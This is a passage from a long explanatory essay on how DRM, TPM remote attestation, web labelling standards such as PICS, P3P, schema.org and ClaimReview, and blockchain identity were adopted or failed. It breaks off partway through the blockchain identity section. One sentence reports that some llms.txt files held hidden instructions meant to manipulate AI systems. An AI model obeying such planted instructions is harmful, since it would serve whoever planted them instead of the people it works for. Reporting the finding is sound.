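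They also concluded that a seller would probably earn more without DRM. A pirated song and an unprotected song from a shop are equally useful, but a song with DRM is less useful than either, so stronger protection makes the legal product worse without removing the free pirated copies it competes with.

The music industry later provided a good test of this prediction. The four major labels removed DRM from their catalogues at different times, so *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (Zhang, 2014) could compare albums that had just lost their protection with albums that still had it. In the published version, removing DRM raised digital music sales by 10%. The figure excludes CDs, so some of the increase may have come from people who would otherwise have bought the CD. It is still hard to reconcile with the labels' fear that unprotected files would destroy the market.

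### Why music sellers gave up copy control

By 2007 the labels were protecting only a small part of the music they sold. According to Steve Jobs, online stores sold fewer than 2 billion protected songs worldwide in 2006, while the labels sold more than 20 billion unprotected songs on CD. Anyone could copy songs from a CD and share them. Jobs asked the labels to let Apple sell songs without DRM and promised that Apple would switch if they agreed.

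Jobs also had a commercial reason to blame the labels. European regulators and consumer groups were criticising Apple because the iPod was the only portable player that could play songs from its store. Jobs replied that Apple had sold only 22 songs for every iPod, less than 3% of what a popular model could hold, so few owners could be locked in. This average does not show how many customers had bought hundreds of songs and would be unable to play them on another brand of player.

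Rod Schultz, a former iTunes engineer, argued in a 2012 paper quoted by Fortune (2014) that the labels gave up DRM because they feared the growing leverage this lock-in gave Apple, not because they disliked DRM. Apple refused to license its system to other companies, saying that the secrets would leak. A rival store could therefore sell to iPod owners only if it sold unprotected files, so the labels' insistence on DRM kept such rivals out.

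EMI was the first major label to let Apple sell its songs without DRM. In January 2009, Apple's *Changes Coming to the iTunes Store* (2009) announced that Universal, Sony BMG and Warner had joined it. Eight million songs were available without DRM that day, and the remaining two million were due by the end of March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Apple offers variable pricing, more DRM-free music on iTunes* (2009). In return, Apple stopped insisting on 99 cents for every song, as TV Technology's *Apple iTunes removes copy protection* reported. The labels had wanted flexible prices for years. This supports Schultz's view that the negotiations were about market power, since the labels gave up their protection against piracy to gain control over prices.

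### Film streaming and the browser standard

Film companies faced the same darknet but kept DRM. Biddle and colleagues had expected films to be safer for a while, because few people would bother to download such large files when a rental cost a few dollars. Faster connections later removed that obstacle, so by this reasoning the studios should have dropped DRM as the labels did.

Several differences help explain why they did not. Film had no equivalent of the 20 billion unprotected songs, because the DVD included encryption from the start. People broke that encryption early on, but Biddle and colleagues themselves observed that protected DVDs "succeeded beyond the wildest expectations of the industry". Viewers evidently did not mind copy control as long as the disc played. Streaming makes copy control even less noticeable, because a subscriber pays to watch and loses access anyway when the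 subscription ends, whereas someone who buys a song expects to keep it and move it to the next device.

Studios also avoided depending on one company's DRM system. Streaming sites at first needed plugins, extra programs that viewers installed in their browsers. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, spent six years developing a replacement called Encrypted Media Extensions (EME). When a viewer presses play, the browser signals that the film needs a key. The web page passes a request from a decryption module on the viewer's device to the service's licence server, which checks the subscription and returns a licence. The module then decrypts the film. EME standardises the messages but leaves the choice of module open, so a service can support several competing DRM systems with much the same web page.

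W3C (2017) published EME as an official standard after 108 members voted for it and 57 against, with 20 abstaining. The margin was narrow for an organisation that tries to work by consensus, and its chief executive called the argument one of the most divisive in its history. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved In Secret* (2017) attributed the outcome to pressure from Netflix and the Motion Picture Association of America, the studios' trade group.

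The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had proposed a compromise in which companies that helped write the standard would promise not to use laws like the DMCA against people who bypassed DRM for lawful purposes such as security research. In its appeal, EFF complained that W3C had never put this promise to its members, and it resigned when EME became a standard. The earlier cases give its concern some weight. SDMI's supporters had threatened Felten's team over a research paper. Russinovich was not the first researcher to find problems in Sony BMG's software, and Mulligan and Perzanowski attribute the others' silence to the legal risk of such research. If a flaw in a decryption module stays secret for the same reason, everyone who uses that module remains exposed.

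Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor and W3C's director, replied that people would watch encrypted films anyway and were safer doing so in a browser than in a separate app. EME was also voluntary, so a browser could omit it, though it would then play only unencrypted video. The major browsers already contained EME, so W3C could have done little to stop it by refusing to make it a standard. According to Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a "Recommendation or Web Standard"*, the new status would probably change little commercially.

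W3C estimated that hundreds of millions of people used EME in 2017 through Netflix and similar subscription services. A few companies decided to adopt it on behalf of nearly all these users, as happened with DKIM in email. The organisation behind ATSC 3.0, the next American broadcast standard, also included EME in its rules for protecting content. This gave broadcasters a voluntary route towards protection similar to what they had lost in court.

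Film DRM has thus reached the last stage of adoption, with the studios as the relying parties. Berners-Lee acknowledged that some producers would not release expensive work without protection, so a service needs DRM to get their films. In music, according to Jobs, Apple's contracts gave it a few weeks to repair its DRM if someone broke it, after which the labels could withdraw their entire catalogue. Apple could comply fully by maintaining its DRM, even while copies of the same songs circulated freely elsewhere. If film contracts work in a similar way, DRM can satisfy every studio and every service without reducing piracy, because a person who downloads an unprotected copy never uses the player that enforces the rules.

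## Trusted computing and remote attestation on personal computers

Trusted computing is a family of hardware and software designs that let a computer prove to another party which programs it is running. Sellers of protected music had to hide their keys in software, which a PC's owner could inspect and alter. A chip that revealed any alteration would have let them refuse to send songs to a modified player, and let banks refuse connections from infected computers.

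In October 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance to write a common standard, and more than 70 companies joined in the first month. The alliance published its first specification in 2000, and IBM was selling ThinkPad laptops with a suitable chip by May 2002, according to *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003). The Trusted Computing Group replaced the alliance in 2003.

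Microsoft unveiled a more ambitious plan, Palladium, in June 2002 and renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base the following January. The project began in 1997 as a search for ways to protect films and other content on PCs. Peter Biddle and Paul England, who helped write the darknet paper, both worked on it. Anderson quotes Bill Gates as saying that Microsoft had started with music and then realised that "e-mail and documents were far more interesting domains".

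Palladium would have run a small second operating system, the nexus, beside Windows. A Microsoft technical FAQ (2003) described four protections for programs written for the nexus. No other program, not even Windows, could read their memory. Keystrokes and screen output would travel along a protected path. Sealed storage would encrypt a program's data so that only that program, or others it trusted, could open it. Remote attestation would give another computer signed proof of what software had produced a piece of data. These protections required redesigned processors, chipsets and graphics hardware as well as the new chip.

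Microsoft wrote that the PC would become a platform for trusted operations spanning several computers, and named secure login and data exchange as likely uses. Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge and a leading critic, suggested uses that might attract businesses and governments. An auction site could require customers to use approved bidding software, and an army could ensure that only PCs certified by its own security agency could open its documents. Some press reports said the technology would end spam and viruses, but Microsoft denied this in its FAQ.

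### How a computer reports what it is running

The chip, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), holds keys that software cannot read and a set of registers, which are small memory slots for hashes. Sailer, Zhang and colleagues (2004), in *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*, explain how the registers work. Restarting the computer sets a register to zero. After that, software can change it only by submitting a measurement, which is the hash of a program. The chip then computes:

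new value = H(old value joined to measurement)

H is a hash function. As the computer starts up, each program measures the next one and submits the result before launching it.

A toy version with two-digit hashes shows the effect. The function H joins the old value and the measurement, in that order, into a four-digit number, divides it by 97 and returns the remainder. In this example, the computer loads three programs, with measurements 12, 34 and 56.

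| Program | Measurement | Old value joined to measurement | New register value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 0012 | 12 |
| Boot loader | 34 | 1234 | 70 |
| Operating system kernel | 56 | 7056 | 72 |

If malware alters the boot loader so that its measurement becomes 35, the register goes to 71 and ends at 75 instead of 72. The order matters too, since loading the original kernel before the original boot loader would give 19. The altered boot loader cannot prevent its own measurement, because the firmware submitted it before the boot loader ran. It could try to return the register to 72 by submitting extra measurements. This is easy with two-digit hashes, where a measurement of 41 would change the register from 75 to 72, but the original chips used 160-bit hashes, for which no feasible search would find the right number.

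Suppose a bank wants to check this computer before showing its owner an account. The bank sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the register's value, so an attacker cannot reuse a report from before the infection. The computer returns the signed report with a log of every measurement. The bank uses a certificate for the signing key to confirm that a genuine TPM made the signature, then applies the rule above to the logged measurements. If the result is also 72, nobody has removed or changed an entry in the log. Finally, the bank looks up each measurement on its list of approved programs.

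Sailer and colleagues at IBM built such a system for Linux and extended the log to cover ordinary programs as well as the boot sequence. They tested it by attacking a clean machine with lrk5, a popular rootkit. The rootkit replaced the program that records system events, and the replacement appeared in the log with a different measurement.

The method identifies programs but does not test whether they are secure. If an attacker exploits a security hole in an approved browser after it loads, the browser's measurement stays the same. Sailer and colleagues therefore thought their system was better suited to finding some integrity problems than to verifying a whole machine.

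### The cost of an approved list

The bank's job is much easier with the log than with the final register value alone. If the bank accepts 10 versions of the firmware, 5 boot loaders and 20 kernels, there are 1,000 acceptable final values. Ten optional drivers raise the total to more than a million, even if they always load in the same order. With the log, the bank can check each entry separately against a list of only 45 measurements.

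Sailer and colleagues were optimistic about the size of such lists, calling complete fingerprinting of a machine's running software "surprisingly tractable". A workstation that one of them used for writing, programming and browsing never logged more than 500 measurements, and a typical web server logged about 250. These figures are for single machines, whereas a bank would need to recognise every program on all its customers' computers, and each new version of a program has a new measurement.

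*Achieving Attestation with Less Effort* (Huh, Kim and colleagues, 2011) concluded that no service provider would pay to maintain the list of acceptable software that remote attestation requires. Customers use several operating systems and many different antivirus programs and firewalls. Many customers don't update promptly, so the list must include old versions. It must also include new versions immediately, or a bank, for example, would lock out the customers who install security patches first.

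A bank could shorten the list by telling customers what software to run. South Korean banks did something similar without attestation, requiring customers to install particular security programs that worked only with Internet Explorer and therefore tied them to Windows. Huh and colleagues expected most people to resent such rules on their own PCs, and thought no bank would risk losing customers this way unless the law required it. If configurations were standard, attackers would also know exactly where to look for weaknesses.

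They proposed instead that each customer choose a security policy, perhaps one maintained by an antivirus company, and that a small program on the PC check the computer against it. The bank would need to recognise only that program and set some general conditions, such as requiring a policy updated in the past month. This would cut the bank's costs, but somebody else would still have to maintain the detailed list.

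Even the boot sequence remains hard to interpret. *TPMSpy* (2026) reports that PCs still measure their start-up differently depending on vendor, version and configuration, and that most boot components have no precise description of how they use the TPM.

### Who controls the computer

Critics were more worried about what would happen if attestation worked. Anderson argued that its biggest economic effect would be to lock customers in. A law firm that wanted to leave Microsoft Office in 2003 had to install a rival program, retrain its staff and convert its files. If a thousand clients had sent the firm protected documents, it would also need each client's permission to move them. Anderson expected most software companies to adopt the technology because they could then charge competitors for access to their file formats.

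In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, the free software campaigner Richard Stallman called trusted computing "treacherous computing" because the computer would obey software and media companies instead of its owner. In one of his examples, a boss emails an employee an order to do something risky, and the email could become unreadable before the employee needs it as evidence.

In *Trusted Computing* (2003), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Seth Schoen saw real security benefits in the new hardware and directed most of his criticism at attestation. At the time, websites could not reliably tell what software a visitor was using. When Microsoft's MSN briefly refused to serve other companies' browsers, people got in by setting their browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. He argued that attestation would prevent this workaround and let any powerful website dictate its visitors'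 choice of software.

Microsoft replied that owners would decide whether to switch the technology on and which programs could use it, and that the technology could not stop ordinary software from running. Schoen did not consider this a real choice, since a person whose bank demands an attestation can decline only by giving up online banking. Anderson made the same point and predicted that by 2008 the consequences of switching trusted computing off might be intolerable.

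Schoen proposed a compromise called Owner Override. An owner sitting at the computer could order the chip to sign a false report, for example one naming a different browser. Malware could not do this, so a remote party could still detect changes made without the owner's knowledge. The proposal would have protected owners but prevented anyone from using attestation to enforce rules against them. Schoen acknowledged that game companies could not use it to catch cheats, but accepted this because they could not do so with existing PCs either.

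Privacy was a separate complaint. Intel had already faced a public backlash over the serial number in its Pentium III processors, and each TPM contains a unique key that could identify a PC just as well. Microsoft suggested that outside companies act as "pseudo-identity providers", which would check the chip's certificate and issue a new one for a random key. A bank, for example, would see only the random key, but the provider could still record which chip it belonged to. According to *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020), the TPM standard's first attestation scheme also relied on a third party and raised similar concerns. The standard's designers then added Direct Anonymous Attestation, which lets a chip prove that it is a genuine TPM without revealing which one.

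These schemes hid the owner's identity but did not stop services from controlling what software the owner could use with them. A bank can still refuse a computer for running a browser it hasn't approved, even if it can't tell whose computer it is.

### Why Microsoft shelved Palladium

Directions on Microsoft's *Secure PC Effort Continues* (2003) predicted that Palladium would miss the next version of Windows, code-named Longhorn, and that hardware makers might balk at the redesign because customer demand was uncertain.

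In May 2004 Microsoft executives confirmed that they were dropping NGSCB, according to CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* (2004). Mario Juarez, a product manager, told CRN that customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their programs for it. But eWeek's *Microsoft* (2004) later quoted Juarez as saying that the project was "alive and kicking" and that Microsoft was reworking it so that existing programs could use it. A year later, Schoen (2005) reported from Microsoft's hardware conference that Longhorn, which became Windows Vista, had no support for remote attestation. Microsoft staff at the conference argued that the project survived as TPM support and a feature called Secure Startup, according to IT World Canada.

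The controversy may have discouraged some customers, and Microsoft had an obvious reason not to say so. Still, the official explanation is plausible, because Directions on Microsoft had raised the problem of demand a year earlier. It also contradicts Anderson's forecast that software companies would eagerly adopt trusted computing for the power it would give them over competitors, since they were unwilling to do the initial work.

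### Disk encryption and the Windows 11 requirement

Secure Startup became part of BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows Vista. It uses the TPM's registers without reporting them to anyone. In the toy example, the chip would seal the disk's key to the value 72. If a thief starts the laptop with a different operating system, the register ends at another value and the chip does not release the key. If the thief moves the disk to another computer, that computer lacks the chip that can release the key.

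This avoids the bank's problem because the computer only has to match its own earlier state, so nobody needs a list of everyone else's software. It also avoids the dispute over control because, as Schoen noted, authorised users could still back up all their data or move it to another machine. A skilled attacker with the right equipment could extract the key from the hardware, but an ordinary laptop thief is unlikely to try.

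Stallman wrote in a 2015 postscript that the TPM had been "a total failure" as a basis for attestation to enforce copy control, and saw no immediate reason to keep it out of computers. He reversed himself in a 2022 postscript, saying that the newer TPM 2.0 "really does support remote attestation". But Sailer and colleagues had already made attestation work with the older chip in 2004, so a lack of technical capability cannot fully explain why so few people relied on attestation in the years between.

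Windows 11 requires a TPM 2.0 chip, so that version's 72% share is a rough guide to how many PCs contain one, although many PCs running older versions do too. There seems to be no comparable count of how often anyone accepts or refuses a PC because of a remote attestation. Windows checks for the chip locally, and ordinary websites do not request its signed reports.

### Where remote parties do check

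Employers are an exception. An employer that checks computers before letting them access company data usually owns them and has chosen their software, so its list of approved software can be short. Attestation also causes less conflict over control here. Schoen pointed out that a company could use attestation on its own machines even with Owner Override, because the company would be the owner.

Online games are another exception, though the evidence is thin. *Yes for DRM* (excors, 2025), a comment on the Linux news site LWN, said that the shooting game Valorant uses TPM attestation to some extent. Some cheats imitate a TPM in software and send false reports that look innocent, which attestation can expose. The commenter thought the game mainly used the chip as an identity number that is hard to fake, so that banned players could not just open a new account. A player with a separate TPM chip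 could still get around a ban by replacing it. If this account is right, the game avoids most of the work of keeping a list of approved software, because it can recognise a banned chip without knowing what software is on the computer. A game maker can only require a TPM once most of its players have one, so it probably helped that many computers already had TPMs for other reasons.

On phones, remote attestation regularly determines what people can do. Google's Play Integrity service, which absorbed the earlier SafetyNet, checks whether an Android phone is running an official version of the operating system, and app makers can refuse phones that fail. According to Stallman, some banking apps will not run on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android, for this reason. Banks do not have to study thousands of configurations, because Google decides which systems count as official. This removes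 the burden Huh and colleagues described, but does so by giving one company the power Schoen feared. It also locks out some people who deliberately chose a different operating system and have no malware on their phones.

### From consumer PCs to data centres

Intel tried to make attestation more manageable by checking less of the computer. Its Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which arrived in consumer processors in 2015, let a program run part of its code in an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the operating system cannot read. A remote party could check only the code in the enclave, so its list of approved software could consist of a single program.

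SGX still had few uses on home computers. The best known was copy control. Software for playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a PC required SGX. Intel dropped SGX from its consumer Core processors starting with the 11th generation in 2021, but kept it in its Xeon server processors. PCs with the newer consumer chips could not play the discs with that software. A short approved list was therefore not enough to keep SGX on consumer machines, even though film studios relied on SGX.

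On servers, the same idea is now called confidential computing. A hospital that rents a cloud server may want to process patient records without letting the cloud company's staff see them. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions, announced in 2021, isolate a customer's entire virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others) from the cloud company's software. Before sending records, the hospital can request an attestation that the protection is on. Some AI accelerators can now produce similar attestations.

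The hospital has a reason to check what software is running, and it can do so easily because it chose what should be running. The arrangement treats the computer's owner as a possible adversary, which was Schoen's complaint about Palladium. But the owner here is a cloud company that offers the protection to win customers, so it has no reason to object.

Checking an attestation still takes effort. Protocol Labs' *Can Attestation Follow in the Footsteps of TLS?* describes the tools for it as very immature compared with those that set up web encryption automatically. An app developer who wants to warn users when a server's attestation fails must first work out how the app can detect the failure.

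## Machine-readable labels and provenance on the web

Labelling a web page takes only a few lines of machine-readable text, whereas remote attestation needed new chips and a long list of approved software. Labels therefore looked like a much easier way to make the web more reliable. If publishers described their pages accurately, a browser could hide violent pages from children or refuse cookies from sites that sell personal data. From 1996, W3C published several standards for such descriptions.

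### Content ratings instead of censorship

In 1995 the US Congress was debating bills to restrict indecent material online. *Local Control over Filtered WWW Access*, a paper from that year, argued that technical tools for keeping such material from children would defuse the political issue. W3C responded with PICS, the Platform for Internet Content Selection. In *PICS*, Resnick and Miller (1996) proposed controlling what people receive instead of what others may publish, since parents and countries disagree about what is suitable.

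PICS standardised the format of labels and left the choice of categories to whoever issued them. One sample label scores a page at 3 for language, 2 for sex and 0 for violence. The browser would block that page if a parent had set the limit for sex at 1. Publishers could label their own pages, and outsiders could label them through a separate database. The Simon Wiesenthal Center, for example, could label neo-Nazi pages without their owners' help. A label could also contain a hash of the page and a digital signature.

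By May 1996, Microsoft, Netscape and the major online services had already endorsed PICS, according to the Los Angeles Times (1996). Internet Explorer 3.0 let parents switch ratings on, and the search engines Yahoo, Lycos and Excite promised to ask every site in their directories for labels. But *Ratings for news sites?* reported at the time that only two groups had devised systems for publishers to rate their own sites. *censoring the net* (1997) said it was not yet clear whether a critical mass of publishers would take part.

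Most publishers never labelled their pages. A parent had to choose whether the browser should block or allow pages without labels. If one page in a hundred had a label, blocking the rest would remove 99% of the web, and allowing them would let most of the indecent pages through. Few parents would use a filter that did either, so publishers gained little by labelling. In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the main indecency provisions that Congress had passed the year before, which probably also made labelling seem less urgent.

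### Privacy policies that browsers could read

W3C next applied the idea to privacy. *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (Cranor, 2013) cites an estimate that someone who read the privacy policy of each site she visited once a year would spend 244 hours a year doing so. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), whose working group Cranor led, was meant to let browsers read the policies instead. Early supporters hoped that browsers would also negotiate with sites for better terms, but W3C dropped that feature, partly because companies were not interested. *Finally, Agreement on P3P* (Cox, 2002) reports that six of the ten most popular websites were already compatible with P3P when W3C made it an official standard in April 2002.

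A site could publish a full P3P policy and also send a compact one with each cookie, the small file that lets a site recognise a returning browser. The compact policy was a string of short codes. For example, TEL meant the site used the data for telemarketing, and IND meant it kept the data indefinitely.

Microsoft gave companies a strong reason to send these codes. By default, Internet Explorer 6 rejected a third-party cookie, such as an advertiser's, if it came without a compact policy or if the third party declared in the policy that it collected identifiable data without giving users a choice.

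Many sites responded by writing whatever the browser would accept. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) checked compact policies from 33,139 websites for invalid, missing or contradictory codes and found errors in 11,176 of them (34%). Internet Explorer's default settings would have let the cookies through in 98% of those cases. The browser looked only for forbidden combinations of codes and ignored any code it did not recognise. Amazon's entire policy was the made-up code AMZN, and Facebook's in 2009 was HONK.

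Some of the errors were typing mistakes, but a large share came from copying. Leon and colleagues found the same faulty policy 2,756 times and traced it to Microsoft's support site, which recommended it as a way around a cookie problem. Another policy, from a blog post that promised to help cookies "survive any privacy setting", appeared 4,360 times. It contained no detectable errors, so the 34% does not include it. When the researchers examined 30 of the sites that used it, half had no human-readable privacy policy, and none of the other sites' policies properly matched the codes.

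The true share of misleading policies in this sample was therefore probably higher than 34%. But a few companies that hosted many sites accounted for much of the problem, and the error rate falls to 24% if each domain counts once. The sample was also not random, because most of it came from the records of a privacy search engine.

Sites faced almost no penalty for a false policy. TRUSTe, which issued privacy seals, had certified 134 of the sites with errors and acknowledged that its routine reviews did not cover P3P. Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, but by June 2012 no regulator had taken public action over one, according to Cranor. By then, Facebook had replaced the codes with a sentence saying that it had no P3P policy, and Internet Explorer still accepted its cookies.

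Leon and colleagues thought that companies would correct their errors if the browser rejected faulty policies, but conceded that errors that were harder to detect might replace them. The blog's policy, which was valid but wrong, suggests that this concern was justified. Microsoft later removed the feature from Windows 10, according to its *MSIEPrivacySettings element*.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

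Do Not Track was a label sent by the user's browser, which, when the user turned the setting on, added a line to every request asking the site not to track her. Firefox and Internet Explorer both offered it in 2011, but few websites acted on it. A site that honoured the signal risked losing advertising income to competitors that ignored it. W3C spent nearly a decade trying to agree on a standard, including what "tracking" meant.

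Global Privacy Control (GPC) works much the same way. The browser sends a signal that tells each site not to sell or share the user's personal information. The difference is that California's privacy law requires sites to obey the signal, and the state's attorney general began enforcing this requirement in 2022. That August, the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations that included ignoring such signals. At least six other states also make opt-out signals binding.

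GPC still depends on browser makers. Some privacy-focused browsers turn it on by default, but the most popular ones have been slow to offer it. A California law passed in 2025 requires browsers to include an opt-out setting from January 2027. Enforcement also has limits, because outsiders can't see what a company does with data on its own servers, only whether its site still loads advertisers' trackers after receiving the signal.

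### The semantic web and a record of origins

In May 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila set out a much larger plan in *Scientific American*. On their "semantic web", pages would state facts in a form that programs could combine. In their main example, software agents find a suitable physiotherapist for a patient and arrange appointments around her children's schedules. The article warned that agents should doubt what they read until they had checked where it came from.

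W3C's PROV standard, published in 2013, provides a common way to record where things come from. An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for the activity. Suppose Maria draws a chart of river levels from a file of sensor readings. In PROV's text notation, without the header, the record could be:

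```
entity(ex:readings)
entity(ex:chart)
agent(ex:maria)
activity(ex:plotting, 2026-03-02T10:00:00, 2026-03-02T10:05:00)
used(ex:plotting, ex:readings, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:chart, ex:plotting, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:plotting, ex:maria, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:chart, ex:readings)
```

The dashes stand for optional details that Maria left out. A reader with a question knows to ask Maria. If a sensor later proves faulty, a program can search a collection of such records for everything derived from the readings and flag the chart. Software can also catch some contradictions. If another record gives noon as the time the readings file was created, one of the two records must be wrong.

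The last line records which chart depends on which file. The lines about use and generation do not show this, because Maria could have used several files and produced several charts in those five minutes.

None of this proves that the readings are correct, or that Maria wrote the record. PROV does not require a signature, so a forger could type the same eight lines. Newer systems for images and video add signatures to their provenance records.

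PROV is now used mainly in scientific workflows, which are chains of programs that process data. CWLProv stores PROV records for workflows written in the Common Workflow Language, and the software that runs the workflow can write them automatically. FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, also has a provenance format based on PROV. A scientist gets a workflow's record with little extra work and can use it to repeat an analysis or find a mistake, even if no other laboratory uses PROV. The public web offers no comparable benefit because ordinary browsers don't use PROV records.

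### Doctorow's objections

A few months after the *Scientific American* article, the writer Cory Doctorow argued against this kind of optimism in *Metacrap* (2001). *Metacrap* called a world of reliable metadata "a pipe-dream" and listed seven "insurmountable obstacles". There are later examples of all seven.

| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| People lie | Amazon and Facebook sent meaningless codes that kept Internet Explorer from blocking their cookies |
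| People are lazy | Thousands of sites copied a compact policy from a support page or a blog |
| People are "stupid", by which he meant careless | Sites typed the P3P codes OTP and TAI as OPT and TIA |
| People describe themselves badly | The video site Hulu's codes denied that its cookies were linked to identifiable people, but its written policy said they could be |
| Categories are not neutral | W3C's members struggled to agree on what counts as tracking |
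| Any yardstick favours whatever scores well on it | Internet Explorer's filter favoured sites that left out the codes it disliked |
| There is more than one way to describe something | Amazon complained that P3P's fixed options could not fully express its practices |

P3P fits the list of objections almost perfectly, though it is not always clear which objection applies. Hulu's P3P codes, for example, could have been deliberately false or a mistake.

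Doctorow was less accurate about laziness, which he thought would persist however easy labelling became. A recent test is llms.txt, a file in which a website describes itself to AI systems. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes copies of much of the web, analysed 584,107 of these files from July 2026. A plugin had produced two thirds of them, so people will publish labels if software writes them. But only half the files followed the specified structure, and a few contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI systems, which supports his points about carelessness and lying.

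He still saw a use for metadata, but he preferred the kind that computers gather by observing what people do, such as Google's count of the links to a page, because nobody had created those links to help the page get found. That advantage shrank once people learned that links raised a page's ranking and started buying and selling them.

### Why publishers adopted schema.org

Publishers have since labelled far more of the web than Doctorow's essay would suggest. In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing things such as recipes, products and events. If a cookery site marks up a recipe's photograph, cooking time and rating, Google may show them in its search results, making the link more noticeable. The site therefore benefits as soon as one large search engine reads its labels. *Structured Data*, part of HTTP Archive's yearly survey of the web,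 says that search engines played a significant role in the adoption of such markup and made schema.org the preferred vocabulary.

Brinkmann (2025) reported structured data on 51% of the 2.4 billion pages in Common Crawl's October 2024 copy of the web, and on 44% of domains (16.5 million of 37.4 million). In a similar count in 2012, the figures were 12% of pages and fewer than 6% of domains. These figures include vocabularies other than schema.org.

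W3Techs (2026) found JSON-LD, the format Google recommends for schema.org markup, on 52.9% of websites in February 2026. *Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset* (2026) introduced schema.org's first usage statistics, compiled with Google and released in June. According to Search Engine Roundtable, more than 10 million domains use schema.org's "author" label and fewer than 1 million use its "event" label.

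Open Graph is even more common, at 70.1% of websites in the W3Techs survey. Facebook, which had sent Internet Explorer the code HONK, designed these tags to supply the title and picture that appear when someone shares a link. It helped persuade most of the web to label its pages because publishers wanted attractive links on Facebook.

Schema.org's success is weak evidence that publishers would label their pages honestly when doing so would lose them money or visitors. A shop wants customers to see its prices and reviews, and a search engine can compare a price in the markup with the price on the page. But an advertiser gains nothing by disclosing that it sells personal data, and a browser cannot easily check whether it does.

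### ClaimReview and its dependence on Google

ClaimReview applied schema.org to fact-checking, a use closer to governance. A fact-checker adds code to an article to identify the claim examined and the verdict, and a search engine can show both beneath the link. A small group that included Glenn Kessler of *The Washington Post* developed the idea in 2015, and fact-checkers have since tagged more than 250,000 articles, according to Poynter (2025). Google estimated in 2019 that people saw these fact checks about 4 billion times a year. In the European Union, they appeared more than 120 million times in six months of 2024, according to Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025).

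Google decided which articles qualified for fact check rich results. It once restricted how many fact checks a page could contain, which could have made thousands of pages ineligible, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Changes Eligibility for Fact Check Rich Results*. On 12 June 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would stop showing ClaimReview in search results, saying that this markup and six other types were not commonly used in Search and no longer gave users significant extra value.

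Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, said that fact-checkers had received no warning. It linked the decision to competition over AI and to pressure from the US administration against moderating content, but admitted that it did not know Google's reasons. Full Fact had an interest in the matter, since Google's charitable arm had funded its tools until that year. Google also dropped other types, including vehicle listings and course information, and announced that November in *Here's an update on our efforts to simplify the search results page* (2025) that it was phasing out more little-used features. This gives Google's explanation some support but does not rule out a political motive.

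Google also told the International Fact-Checking Network that, in its tests, removing the display had no effect on traffic to the pages. This suggests that the billions of appearances brought fact-checkers few extra visitors. But readers who saw the verdict in the search results had no need to click, so traffic is a poor measure of whether the labels informed anyone. The number of appearances is not much better, because it does not show how many people read the verdict or changed their minds.

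The ClaimReview standard still exists, and any other company may use it. Duke Reporters' Lab (2025) uses the tags to count fact checks, and found about 6% fewer in 2025 than in 2024. That count dates from the month of Google's announcement, so it cannot show whether fact-checkers stopped tagging afterwards. Most fact-checkers have kept working. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reports 437 active projects in June 2026, about 4% fewer than a year earlier. Many had also lost funding from Meta and other sources, so the small decline is weak evidence of the effect of losing ClaimReview.

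Fact-checkers suddenly lost the place where most people had seen their labels, although neither the standard nor the quality of their work had changed. Bill Adair, who directs the Duke lab, urges them to keep tagging in the hope that AI search tools will use the data. Some fact-checkers already use ClaimReview to supply chatbots, but they would probably need Google or another large AI company to adopt it to reach as large an audience as before.

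## Blockchain identity

Self-sovereign identity was an attempt to let people prove who they are without depending on a company, as fact-checkers depended on Google to display their labels. Someone who signs in to other websites with a Google or Facebook account can lose access to all of them if the company closes that account, and the company can see which sites she visits. Windley (2016) told readers in *Principles of Self-Sovereign Identity* that they probably controlled none of their online identities.

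Christopher Allen, a co-author of the TLS standard for encrypting web connections, popularised the term in April 2016 with the essay *The Path to Self-Sovereign Identity*. In his account, digital identity began with central authorities and moved on to logins shared across several sites. Later "user-centric" designs put users at the centre of the identity process, but Allen wanted users to be its "rulers". He listed ten principles, including control, consent, portability and revealing as little information as possible. He wrote the essay to start a discussion before a United Nations summit on identity.

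Several companies thought blockchains could put these principles into practice. A blockchain, or distributed ledger, is a shared record that many computers copy and update under agreed rules, so no single operator can quietly change it. One of them, Evernym, designed a blockchain for identity, called Sovrin, and gave it to a new nonprofit in September 2016. In Evernym's *Sovrin Foundation Launches First Dedicated Self-Sovereign Identity Network* (2016), Phillip Windley, the nonprofit's chair, promised less fraud, simpler logins and less government red tape. In *Announcing the Sovrin Foundation* (2016), Windley wrote that the ledger would "replace today's centralized identity intermediaries".

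### A nurse proves that she has a licence

With self-sovereign identity, a nurse applying for a hospital job would prove she is licensed by showing a verifiable credential, a signed digital statement that she keeps on her phone. The credential resembles the personal certificates of the 1990s, but it can state any fact about her and she decides who sees it.

The nursing board that issues her licence first creates a pair of keys. It writes the public key to the ledger together with a decentralised identifier (DID), a string of characters that software can use to find the key. The board does this once, not for every nurse.

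After checking the nurse's qualifications, the board signs a credential with its private key. The credential contains her name, her licence number, an expiry date and a public key from the wallet app on her phone. The app stores the credential, and none of her personal details go on the ledger.

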